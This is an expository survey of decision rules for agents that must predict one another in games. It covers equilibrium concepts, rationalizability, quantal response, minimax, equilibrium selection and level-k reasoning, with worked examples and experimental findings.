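# Decision rules for learning agents that must predict other agents in games

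## Games, strategies and the problem of mutual prediction

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what all the participants do. The participants, or agents, may be people, firms or software. To work out what its own actions are worth, an agent needs some expectation about what the others will do, and they need the same about it. A decision rule is a procedure for choosing an action based on the agent's payoffs, expectations and experience. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many decision rules for these situations, and they describe nearly all of them with the same few terms.

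### Two games

A game consists of some agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that agent, all things considered, so an agent always prefers a higher payoff.

In matching pennies, two agents each put down a coin at the same time, showing either heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. Each cell below gives the matcher's payoff first.

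| Matcher ↓ / Mismatcher → | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

| Row agent ↓ / Column agent → | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
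| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, after every history it can observe. A game played once has no history, so a strategy is either a single action or a mixed strategy, which chooses an action at random with set probabilities. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) calculates the expected payoffs of two mixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. The row agent cooperates with probability 0.5 and the column agent with probability 0.25, independently. Both cooperate with probability 0.125, only the row agent does with probability 0.375, only the column agent does with probability 0.125, and both defect with probability 0.375. The row agent's payoffs in these four outcomes are 3, 0, 5 and 1, so its expected payoff is 0.125 × 3 + 0.375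 × 0 + 0.125 × 5 + 0.375 × 1 = 1.375. The column agent, which defects more often, has an expected payoff of 2.625.

A belief is an agent's probability distribution over what the others will do, and a best response is an action or strategy with the highest expected payoff given a belief. Suppose the matcher believes that the mismatcher will show heads with probability 0.7. The matcher's expected payoff is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 from heads and −0.4 from tails, so heads is the best response. The matcher does best by playing heads every time, not 70% of the time, because any chance of playing tails lowers its expected payoff. Heads is the best response whenever the believed probability of heads is above one half. At exactly one half, both actions have an expected payoff of 0, so either action or any mixture of them is a best response.

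### Finding the equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. In a two-agent game, one can look for an equilibrium by holding one agent's strategy fixed, checking whether the other agent could do better by changing its own, and then swapping their roles.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 3 from cooperating and 5 from defecting. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Defecting is the best response either way, and since the game is symmetric, the same is true for the column agent. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, with 1 for each agent, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation. Epsilon-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than epsilon by changing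 its strategy alone, gives a measure of how far mutual cooperation is from being stable. When both agents cooperate, either can gain 5 − 3 = 2 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium only when epsilon is 2 or more.

Matching pennies has no equilibrium in single actions, because the mismatcher gains by switching whenever the coins match and the matcher gains by switching whenever they differ. Any equilibrium must therefore involve mixing, and an agent will mix only between actions with equal expected payoffs. If the mismatcher shows heads with probability q, the matcher expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. These are equal only at q = 1/2. The same calculation for the mismatcher's payoffs shows that the matcher must also show heads with probability 1/2, so in the unique equilibrium both agents toss a fair coin and each expects 0. John Nash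 proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium if agents may mix.

### Playing more than once

In a repeated game, the same agents play the same game over many rounds, and a strategy is a full plan that can depend on what has happened so far. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent playing grim trigger cooperates until the other agent defects, then defects forever. An agent playing tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the other agent's last move. To compare streams of payoffs, theorists multiply a payoff that arrives t rounds from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A payoff of x in every round is then worth x/(1 − γ) in total.

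Whether cooperation can last depends on the discount factor γ. Against grim trigger, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting yields 5 once and 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when γ is 1/2 or more. At γ = 0.4, the agent gets 5.0 from cooperating and 5.67 from defecting. At γ = 0.6, it gets 7.5 and 6.5. Two agents that both play grim trigger are therefore in equilibrium if γ is at least 1/2, even though mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game.

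Tit-for-tat punishes a defection for only one round, and Garrido-Merchán shows that this changes the best response. At γ = 0.6, an agent facing tit-for-tat gets 7.5 from always cooperating and 6.5 from always defecting, but 7.81 from alternating between defection and cooperation. Always cooperating becomes the best response only from γ = 2/3. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat look identical to a partner that has always cooperated, since both cooperate in every round, yet at γ = 0.6 they call for different best responses. An agent can therefore predict every move correctly and still lack the knowledge it needs of how the other would respond to a move that nobody has made yet.

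### The regress

How much an agent needs a forecast depends on the game. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma it needs none, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both go for the stag, a hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 regardless, and one who goes for the stag alone gets 1. The best choice therefore depends on the forecast, since the stag is worth trying only if the other hunter will join with probability above 2/3. But the forecasts are self-fulfilling, because hunters who expect each other to go for the stag will both do so, and the same is true of the hare.

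In matching pennies, trying to predict the other player never settles on an answer, because each further step of reasoning changes it. If the matcher is certain that the mismatcher will play heads, it plans heads. A mismatcher that foresees this plans tails. A matcher that foresees that also plans tails, and the mismatcher's best response is then heads, which is where the reasoning began.

However intelligent they are, the two agents cannot both be certain what the other will do, predict correctly and play a best response. Suppose they did. They would end up in one of the four cells of the table, and in every cell one agent loses and would have won by turning its coin over. That agent correctly predicted the other's move, so it could have known this, and its action was therefore not a best response.

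Uncertain predictions can avoid this problem. If each agent expects the other to play heads or tails with equal probability, and both do toss a fair coin, their beliefs are correct and neither could do better. But an agent with that belief expects the same payoff from either action, so it has no reason to toss the coin, even though the other agent's belief is accurate only if it does. Rationality alone doesn't lead the agents to these beliefs either. As Garrido-Merchán points out, heads is a best response to one belief and tails to another, so an agent that rules out only actions that are never a best response will rule out neither. Equilibrium adds the assumption that each agent's belief about the other is correct, which needs a separate justification.

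Mutual prediction has been a problem in game theory since the field's founding book of 1944. In it, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered Sherlock Holmes fleeing London by train with Professor Moriarty in pursuit, each trying to guess where the other will get off. They concluded, as Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* recounts, that Holmes "is as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves Victoria Station. This is the chance that the two men pick the same station if each chooses at random with the equilibrium probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in learning programs. To model another agent accurately, an agent has to include the other's beliefs about it. Those beliefs include a model of the first agent's beliefs, and so on without end. The paper treats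 consistent mutual prediction, in which all these forecasts agree with one another, as a central problem for agents that learn together.

### How agents come by their strategies

Most artificial agents get their strategies from training, often without anyone computing an equilibrium. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. Its policy depends on the weights of a neural network, which are a large set of adjustable numbers. The agent acts and receives a reward, which in a game is its payoff, and the training procedure then shifts the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. If such a learner plays the matcher against an opponent that shows heads 70% of the time, heads earns it 0.4 a round on average and tails loses it 0.4, so training pushes its probability of heads towards 1. Always playing heads is the best response, and the learner can reach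 it without ever representing a belief about the opponent. Meulemans and colleagues call this kind of learning retrospective because it improves a policy using past data.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training in which an agent plays against copies or past versions of itself. As the agent gets better, so do its opponents. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) counts self-play among the four techniques behind the programs that surpassed the strongest humans at chess and Go. However, an agent that plays only its newest copy can become very good at beating its immediate predecessor and forget how to play against other opponents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this strategy collapse. To avoid it, the developers of OpenAI Five, a program that learned the team video game Dota 2, had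 it play 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, then usually apply reinforcement learning to make it useful. The first stage makes the model a predictor of human behaviour, among other things. But Meulemans and colleagues observe that the second stage typically uses this predictor only as a starting point for the policy, not to forecast how other agents will change.

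These models also adapt through in-context learning, which uses the history the model reads within one episode and doesn't change its weights. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, stipulate that the history must contain evidence that improves the model's later decisions; conditioning on a prompt alone is not enough. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, gave a clear example in small networks. They trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma against a large variety of simple opponents. Each opponent was defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which opponent they faced. When tested against particular opponents, they inferred the opponent's type from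 the moves alone and switched to a best response before the episode ended. An agent of this kind can therefore learn at two speeds, quickly from the history of one episode and slowly as training changes its weights.

### Opponents that learn too

Garrido-Merchán notes that when the other agents' strategies are fixed, a learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the usual guarantees for reinforcement learning apply exactly. Those guarantees no longer apply once the other agents are also learning.

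The matcher in the earlier example learned to play heads against an opponent showing heads 70% of the time. If that opponent also learns, it drifts towards tails, which gives it a higher return. By the time it shows heads only 20% of the time, the matcher's average has fallen from 0.4 a round to −0.6, though the matcher's own policy has not changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change while both its policy and the rules of the game stay fixed. Training then pushes the matcher towards tails, the mismatcher follows with heads, and the pair cycle through the same four cells as they did when reasoning about each other's choices. A learner that can represent only single actions, not mixtures, will keep cycling for as long as it is trained, and Garrido-Merchán warns engineers against taking a flat reward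 curve in such a run as a sign that it has settled.

Researchers call this the moving target problem, or non-stationarity. The same action in the same observed state can bring different rewards at different times, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) adds that this effect is stronger the less the agents know about one another's policies. An ordinary environment can change too, as when a robot's joints wear out, but that wear is not a response to what the robot has learned. Another learner does respond to the agent's behaviour, so getting better at the game makes the game harder. Old experience also loses value, because stored rounds record play against strategies that no longer exist. In-context learners have the same problem over shorter periods. As Run and Ding put it, context has a lifetime, because evidence that once identified the situation can later keep the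 agent acting as if that situation still held, and may become useful again if it returns.

### What a decision rule must supply

An agent that has to act among others like itself needs three things from its decision rule. The first is a source of beliefs. Beliefs can come from past play, from an assumption about how the other agent reasons, or from calculating an equilibrium. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) uses past play in repeated negotiation. A language model reads the transcripts of earlier rounds and plays the part of the opponent to predict its next move, because retraining a model after every round would take too much data. A rule that learns from results alone uses a record of what each action has earned in place of beliefs.

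The rule must also deal with the regress that arises when agents predict each other's predictions. It can stop the reasoning after a set number of steps, but an opponent who reasons one step further will then have the advantage. Or it can find beliefs that remain accurate when everyone acts on them. In matching pennies, these beliefs give heads and tails a probability of one half each.

Finally, the agent needs a rule for choosing an action given its beliefs. Best response is the usual rule, but it doesn't determine what an agent should do when it is indifferent between actions. In its usual form, it also treats the other agent's behaviour as fixed while the agent compares its own options. That assumption is hard to defend when the other agent is a copy running the same program, which will very probably make the same choice, or a learner whose future strategy depends on what the agent does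 now.

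## Choosing by equilibrium

An agent that chooses by equilibrium computes a Nash equilibrium from everyone's payoffs, then plays its own part in it. It needs no record of past play, because the same calculation gives both its action and its prediction of the others' actions. Under this rule, the agent defects in the prisoner's dilemma and chooses heads or tails with equal probability in matching pennies.

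It is harder to explain why a rational agent would follow this rule. An agent's part in an equilibrium is a best response only if the others play theirs. Aumann (1987) points out in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that the first of two agents should therefore play its part only if it believes the second will, which makes sense only if the second believes the first will, and so on. He writes that many people will consider this "a plain old circular argument: consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling".

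### What rationality alone rules out

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what agents can infer about each other's play without assuming equilibrium. Bernheim assumes that each agent plays a best response to some belief about the others, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A strategy is rationalizable if an agent could justify playing it under these assumptions.

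To find the rationalizable actions, one first deletes every action that is not a best response to any belief. Rational agents never play these actions, so no agent should expect them. One then deletes every action that is a best response only to beliefs that give deleted actions positive probability, and repeats this step until no more actions can be deleted. The row agent's payoffs in the following game come from Garrido-Merchán.

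| Row agent ↓ / Column agent → | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Elimination removes bottom first, because it yields only 1, while at least one of top and middle has an expected payoff of at least 2 whatever the row agent believes. It removes right next, because right is a best response only if the column agent gives bottom a probability of at least one half. With right gone, the row agent's best response is top. The agents arrive at top and left, a Nash equilibrium, without assuming that anyone's belief is correct.

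In matching pennies, the same procedure deletes no actions. The two agents' four actions form a cycle in which each is a best response to the one before it, so either agent can justify either of its actions with an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs.

Two agents can sometimes both expect higher payoffs if neither plays its equilibrium action. Bernheim describes a game with a unique Nash equilibrium that gives each agent a payoff of 3. If both agents avoid their equilibrium actions and try to outguess each other, with equal chances of success, each has an expected payoff of 3.5.

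### Knowing what the others believe

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) works out what agents would have to know, beyond that everyone is rational, for their beliefs to form an equilibrium. In the simplest case, if each agent is rational and knows its own payoffs and which actions the others will take, the actions form a Nash equilibrium.

The first theorem in Aumann and Brandenburger's "Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium" is about two agents that are unsure of each other's actions. Suppose both know the payoffs of the game, know that both are rational, and know what each believes about the other's action. Then the two beliefs, read as mixed strategies, form a Nash equilibrium, because each agent can give positive probability only to those actions of the other that are best responses to the other's belief.

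Matching pennies illustrates the theorem. If the matcher believes that the mismatcher will show heads with probability 0.7, its only best response is heads. The mismatcher knows this belief and knows that the matcher is rational, so it is certain that the matcher will show heads, and it will play tails. The matcher knows this too, which contradicts its belief that heads has probability 0.7. The only beliefs that avoid such a contradiction are those in which each player assigns probability one half to the other showing heads.

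Under the theorem, the agents' beliefs form an equilibrium, but their actions are not determined. For example, both agents may choose heads without randomizing, as long as neither can tell what the other will do. This removes the puzzle of why an indifferent agent would randomize. However, an agent that meets all the conditions may still have no reason to prefer one action to another.

Three or more agents need stronger conditions. They must have a common prior, so that their probabilities differ only because their information differs, and their beliefs about one another's actions must be common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger show why with a game in which one agent wants two coins to match, another wants them to differ, and a third bets on the result. The bettor can take a sure 2, or a gamble that pays 3 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium the coins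 are fair and independent, so the gamble is worth 1.5 and the bettor takes the sure 2. But the bettor may have information that makes a match 75% likely, even though each coin, taken alone, still looks fair. The gamble is then worth 2.25. In their construction all three agents are rational, share a prior and know one another's beliefs, and the bettor still gambles. Adding layers of knowledge about knowledge rules this out only if there are infinitely many, as in common knowledge.

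These conditions are demanding because "know" here means "give probability 1 to". Aumann and Brandenburger ask whether anyone can know what another person thinks. They suggest a car buyer who knows what the salesman expects of her because she has seen his statistics on how customers bargain, but they don't rely much on this example. An agent that estimates another's beliefs from a limited record of play can rarely justify that certainty. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so agents can also happen to reach an equilibrium while knowing very little.

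*Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) collects several stories about how agents might come to share the right expectations. Game theorists might give every player the same advice, players with identical information might form identical forecasts, or players might talk beforehand and reach an unenforceable agreement. In each story, if the advice, forecasts or agreement were not an equilibrium, someone who expected the others to act accordingly would do something else. This is a good argument that any established way of playing must be an equilibrium, but it helps an agent much less when no way of playing has been established.

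### Correlated equilibrium

Agents in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently. Aumann's correlated equilibrium drops this restriction. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows, then privately tells each agent its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying, given what it can infer about the others' instructions from its own.

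Aumann's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would like the other to swerve.

| Row agent ↓ / Column agent → | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and gets 2 while the other goes straight and gets 7. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 4.67. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only their own move. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying yields 7 and disobeying yields 6. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so obeying yields an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and disobeying (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore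 obey, and each has an expected payoff of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, which is more than in the mixed equilibrium.

Garrido-Merchán calculates that the mediator can get the drivers at most 5.25 each, by telling both to swerve half the time and sending each one straight a quarter of the time. A driver told to swerve is then indifferent between obeying and going straight. If the mediator told both to swerve any more often, that driver would do better by going straight.

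Correlated equilibrium can also arise without a mediator. Aumann proves that if agents have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff given its information, the probabilities of their combined actions form a correlated equilibrium. Agents do not need to know each other's beliefs. Some simple learning procedures also lead to correlated equilibrium, without any assumptions about knowledge.

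The theorem depends heavily on the common prior, an assumption that Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls controversial. Aumann defends it by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. He also gives an example without a common prior, a game in which whatever one player wins the other loses, yet each expects to win 3. Each assigns a probability of 2/3 to the outcomes in which it wins 9 and 1/3 to those in which it loses 9. Both players are rational given their beliefs, but those beliefs cannot both be correct. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) shows that common knowledge of rationality alone, when players may believe their opponents' choices are correlated, is equivalent to a form of correlated equilibrium in which priors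 may differ. Without the common prior, then, the argument supports only rationalizability.

### Allowing for mistakes

Equilibrium also assumes that agents never make mistakes, but people do. In the centipede game, two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or passes, which lets the pot grow. In every Nash equilibrium, the first player takes the larger share immediately. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) reports that fewer than 10% do so in laboratory experiments.

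McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced best responses with noisy ones. In the most common version, the logit, an agent plays action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ_b exp(λu(b)),

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a against the others' strategies, and the sum runs over all the agent's actions b. Better actions are more likely, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The precision λ sets how sharply the agent responds to differences in payoff. Against an opponent showing heads 70% of the time, the matcher, with payoffs of 0.4 and −0.4, plays heads with probability 0.5 at λ = 0, 0.69 at λ = 1 and 0.98 at λ = 5.

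In a quantal response equilibrium, every agent responds in this noisy way to the others' actual play. Suppose matching on heads now wins the matcher 2 from the mismatcher, while the other results still transfer 1. In the Nash equilibrium of this game, both agents show heads with probability 0.4. Garrido-Merchán calculates that at λ = 1 the matcher shows heads with probability 0.489 and the mismatcher with probability 0.391. At λ = 100, these probabilities are 0.401 and 0.399. In general, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria as λ grows.

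Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without further limits on the errors, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game, so no data could refute it. Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work nearly always assumes independent errors drawn from the same distribution for every action. Under that assumption, an agent with two actions must choose the better one at least half the time, a prediction that data can contradict.

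Quantal response equilibrium works better as a forecast than as a rule to follow. An agent that expects others to err in this way should play an exact best response to their errors, without adding its own. The agent also needs a value for λ, which can't be derived from the payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated it from experimental data.

### The minimax guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and an agent can have a reason to play its part in an equilibrium without relying on beliefs about the other player. It can choose a minimax strategy, which has the highest worst-case expected payoff. In the game with the bonus for matching on heads, a matcher that shows heads with probability 0.4 expects 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 if the mismatcher shows heads, and −0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 if it shows tails. The matcher therefore expects 0.2 however the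 mismatcher plays, even if the mismatcher can predict everything except the result of the random draw.

The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, establishes that this is also the most the matcher can secure against good play. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, explains it by asking whether it is better to move first or second. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has to reveal an action first will lose. A player who has to reveal only a mixed strategy can choose each action with probability 1/3 and lose nothing by it. The theorem extends this to every two-player zero-sum game. With A the matrix of the first player's payoffs, and x and y the two mixed strategies,

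max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy.

The left side is what the first player can guarantee when it commits first, and the right side is what it can guarantee when the second player commits first. Their common value is the value of the game. Roughgarden proves that a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of such a game exactly when both are minimax strategies. All the equilibria therefore have the same payoffs, and an agent can play its strategy from any of them. It can find such a strategy efficiently by choosing the probabilities that maximise a number v, where v is no more than its expected payoff against each of the opponent's actions. Programs that play poker by searching for an equilibrium rely on this guarantee.

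In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff but can miss the chance to earn more from a predictable opponent. In matching pennies, a player trying to match an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time averages 0 by flipping a fair coin and 0.4 by always playing heads. Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy can earn less than its equilibrium payoff if the other player deviates. A driver in chicken who swerves with probability 2/3, as in the mixed equilibrium, expects 4.67 if the other driver does the same, but only 1.33 if the other always goes straight. Always swerving would have guaranteed 2. Equilibria are also harder to compute outside zero-sum games. Roughgarden sets out evidence that no efficient algorithm exists for finding a Nash equilibrium in two-player games in general.

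### Which equilibrium to play

An agent that can compute every equilibrium of a game may still not know which action to choose, because there can be several. In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to go for the stag, which gives them 4 each, and another for both to go for the hare, which gives them 3 each. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter goes for the stag with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 3. If one hunter plays its part in the first equilibrium and the other plays its part in the second, both have followed the rule correctly, but the one who goes for the stag alone gets 1.

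An agent could use a rule to select among equilibria, but plausible rules disagree. One rule is to choose the equilibrium with the highest payoffs, in which both agents hunt the stag. Another is to choose the action with the higher average payoff against a partner equally likely to hunt either animal. That action is hunting the hare, which yields 3, while hunting the stag yields an average of 2.5.

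McKelvey and Palfrey's model offers a third method. They show that in almost all games the logit equilibrium selects a single Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero. The method starts from uniform play at λ = 0 and follows the solution as λ rises. In the stag hunt, the hunters go for the stag 50% of the time at λ = 0, about 20% at λ = 1 and 2% at λ = 2, so this method also selects the hare. But a hunter has reason to adopt any of these methods only if the other hunter is likely to adopt one that gives the same answer, so the circularity that Aumann described in choosing actions also arises in choosing selection rules.

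Conflicting interests make selection harder still. In the battle of the sexes, one agent prefers the opera and the other football, but both want to go together. Each gets 2 if they go together to its favourite event, 1 if they go together to the other, and nothing if they separate. The only Nash equilibrium that gives them equal payoffs is mixed. Each agent chooses its own favourite with probability 2/3, so they separate with probability 5/9 and each expects 0.67, less than either would get in the other two equilibria. If they chose the event by a coin toss that both could see, each would expect 1.5. Following the coin would be a correlated equilibrium, but they would first have to agree to use it.

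People often coordinate using information that the payoffs leave out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of a focal point, an option that stands out enough for people to expect one another to choose it. In one of his informal experiments, groups of three had to order the letters A, B and C without communicating, and won only if all three gave the same order. In the three roles, 9 of 12, 10 of 12 and 14 of 16 people wrote ABC. At those rates, a trio would agree on ABC about 55% of the time, compared with a 3% chance of agreeing on any order if all three chose at random. Schelling also asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal.

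Bernheim uses the New York example to show where focal points fail. If natives go to Grand Central and tourists to the Empire State Building, and each knows the other's habit, a native who has to meet a tourist has no obvious place to go. A focal point depends on a background that both parties share and know they share. An agent that receives only a table of payoffs, with no meaningful names for the actions, has even less information for finding one.

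Equilibrium itself can be a focal point if everyone has learned to expect it. Bernheim regards this as a claim about psychology that may be true of only some players. He suggests it may often be more accurate to assume that people try to outsmart one another and believe their opponents are doing the same.

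## Reasoning a fixed number of steps ahead

If people try to outsmart one another, as Bernheim suggests, they have to stop reasoning somewhere. Level-k theory assumes that each player reasons for a fixed number of steps and then acts. The starting point, called level 0 or the anchor, is a rough idea of how someone would choose without thinking about the other players. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on.

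In a two-player game, let s_0 be the level-0 strategy, which most researchers take to be a random choice with equal probabilities. Then for every k ≥ 1,

s_k = a best response to the other player's s_{k−1},

and a player with several best responses chooses among them with equal probability. The rule needs both players' payoffs, an anchor and a value of k. It returns an action after k rounds of calculation, without checking whether the belief behind that action is correct, so it avoids the circularity that Aumann described. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, quote the economist Reinhard Selten's view that the natural way to look at games is "not based on circular concepts, but rather on a step-by-step reasoning procedure".

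Level-k reasoning is related to the elimination procedure behind rationalizability. *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) points out that a level-k player's action survives k rounds of deleting dominated actions. In the earlier game with top, middle and bottom, the row agent chooses top, its equilibrium action, from level 2 upwards. Games with many moves are harder because an agent may have to revise its view of the other's reasoning during play, which requires nested models of other agents.

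### Guessing two thirds of the average

The best-known test of these ideas is a guessing game. Every player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The game is based on John Maynard Keynes's 1936 comparison of the stock market to newspaper competitions in which readers won by picking the faces that other readers would find prettiest. Keynes wrote that competitors end up "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

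The average can't exceed 100, so two thirds of it can't exceed 66.7, and no player has a reason to guess higher than that. If everyone sees this, no player has a reason to guess above 44.4 either. Repeating the argument forever leaves only 0, the unique Nash equilibrium.

Level-k reasoning starts from 50, the average of random guesses. A level-1 player guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3, a level-2 player guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. (These figures ignore the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.)

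Camerer, Ho and Chong's cognitive hierarchy changes what a player believes about the others. A level-k player no longer expects everyone else to be at level k − 1, but thinks they are spread over all the levels below k. If f(h) is the true share of players at level h, a level-k player believes that the share at each lower level is

g_k(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)).

A level-k player correctly estimates the relative sizes of the lower levels, but gives no probability to meeting anyone at level k or above. The true share of players at each level h follows a Poisson distribution, f(h) = e^(−τ) τ^h / h!, where τ is the average number of steps. The ratio of level k players to level k − 1 players is τ/k, which shrinks as k grows. Camerer and colleagues chose this distribution because each further step of reasoning puts more strain on working memory.

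If τ is 1.5, levels 0 and 1 are in the ratio 40:60, so a level-2 player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7. The same calculation gives the guesses at higher levels.

| Level | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
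| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

As players take more steps, level-k guesses fall towards 0, while cognitive hierarchy guesses level off at about 22.3. This limit is two thirds of the average guess across the whole hierarchy, so cognitive hierarchy players who take more steps come closer to the winning number. Under level-k, extra steps can move a player further from it. If a population with the same share of players at each level guessed by the level-k rule, the average would be 30.3 and the winning number 20.2. A level-2 player would miss by only 2, but a level-5 player, guessing 6.6, would miss by more than a level-1 player.

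Camerer and colleagues give another reason to prefer the mixture. In a market entry game, players decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Entrants gain if there is room for all of them and lose if there isn't. A level-1 player expects half of the others to enter, so it enters whenever there is room for more than half. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1, so it does the reverse, and higher levels keep alternating. Total entry should then jump once, at the halfway point. In experiments, it rises steadily with the size of the market, roughly as the cognitive hierarchy predicts.

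Both rules also select the hare in the stag hunt, because a level-1 hunter best-responds to a partner who is equally likely to hunt either animal, and every higher level then chooses the hare too. Camerer and colleagues show that group size matters when catching the stag requires everyone to take part. A level-1 player puts the chance of success at 1/2 with two players but at 1/4 with three, because two others must join. This fits the experimental finding that larger groups choose the safe option more often.

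### How far people reason

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 166 people play the guessing game in groups of 15 to 18, for four rounds and a prize of about $13 a round. Some groups had to guess two thirds of the average, others one half or four thirds. In the two-thirds groups, the first guesses averaged 36.7 and nobody chose 0. Nearly half the guesses were close to 33.3 or 22.2, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. When the target was half the average, guesses clustered around 25 and 12.5, as level-k predicts.

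Guesses fell over the four rounds, and by the last one the median in each two-thirds group was between 3 and 10. Nagel found little sign that this came from deeper reasoning. When she measured each guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth was still two steps. The players were mostly taking the same number of steps from a lower starting point.

Nagel's game can't show that people were using level-k reasoning, because another method produces the same guesses. A player who rules out guesses above 66.7 and treats the rest as equally likely expects an average of 33.3 and guesses 22.2, just like a level-2 player. Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed two-person games in which the two methods produce different guesses. Each player has a range of allowed guesses and earns more the closer their guess is to a given multiple of their partner's guess.

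Suppose one player can guess from 100 to 500 and aims for 0.7 times its partner's guess, while the partner can guess from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times the first player's guess. At level 1, the first player expects 600, the middle of the partner's range, and guesses 420. At level 2, it expects the partner to guess 390, which is 1.3 times 300, the middle of the first player's range, so it guesses 273. If it only rules out the partner's dominated guesses, it is left with the range from 300 to 650 and guesses 332.5, which is 0.7 times the middle of that range. Its equilibrium guess is 210.

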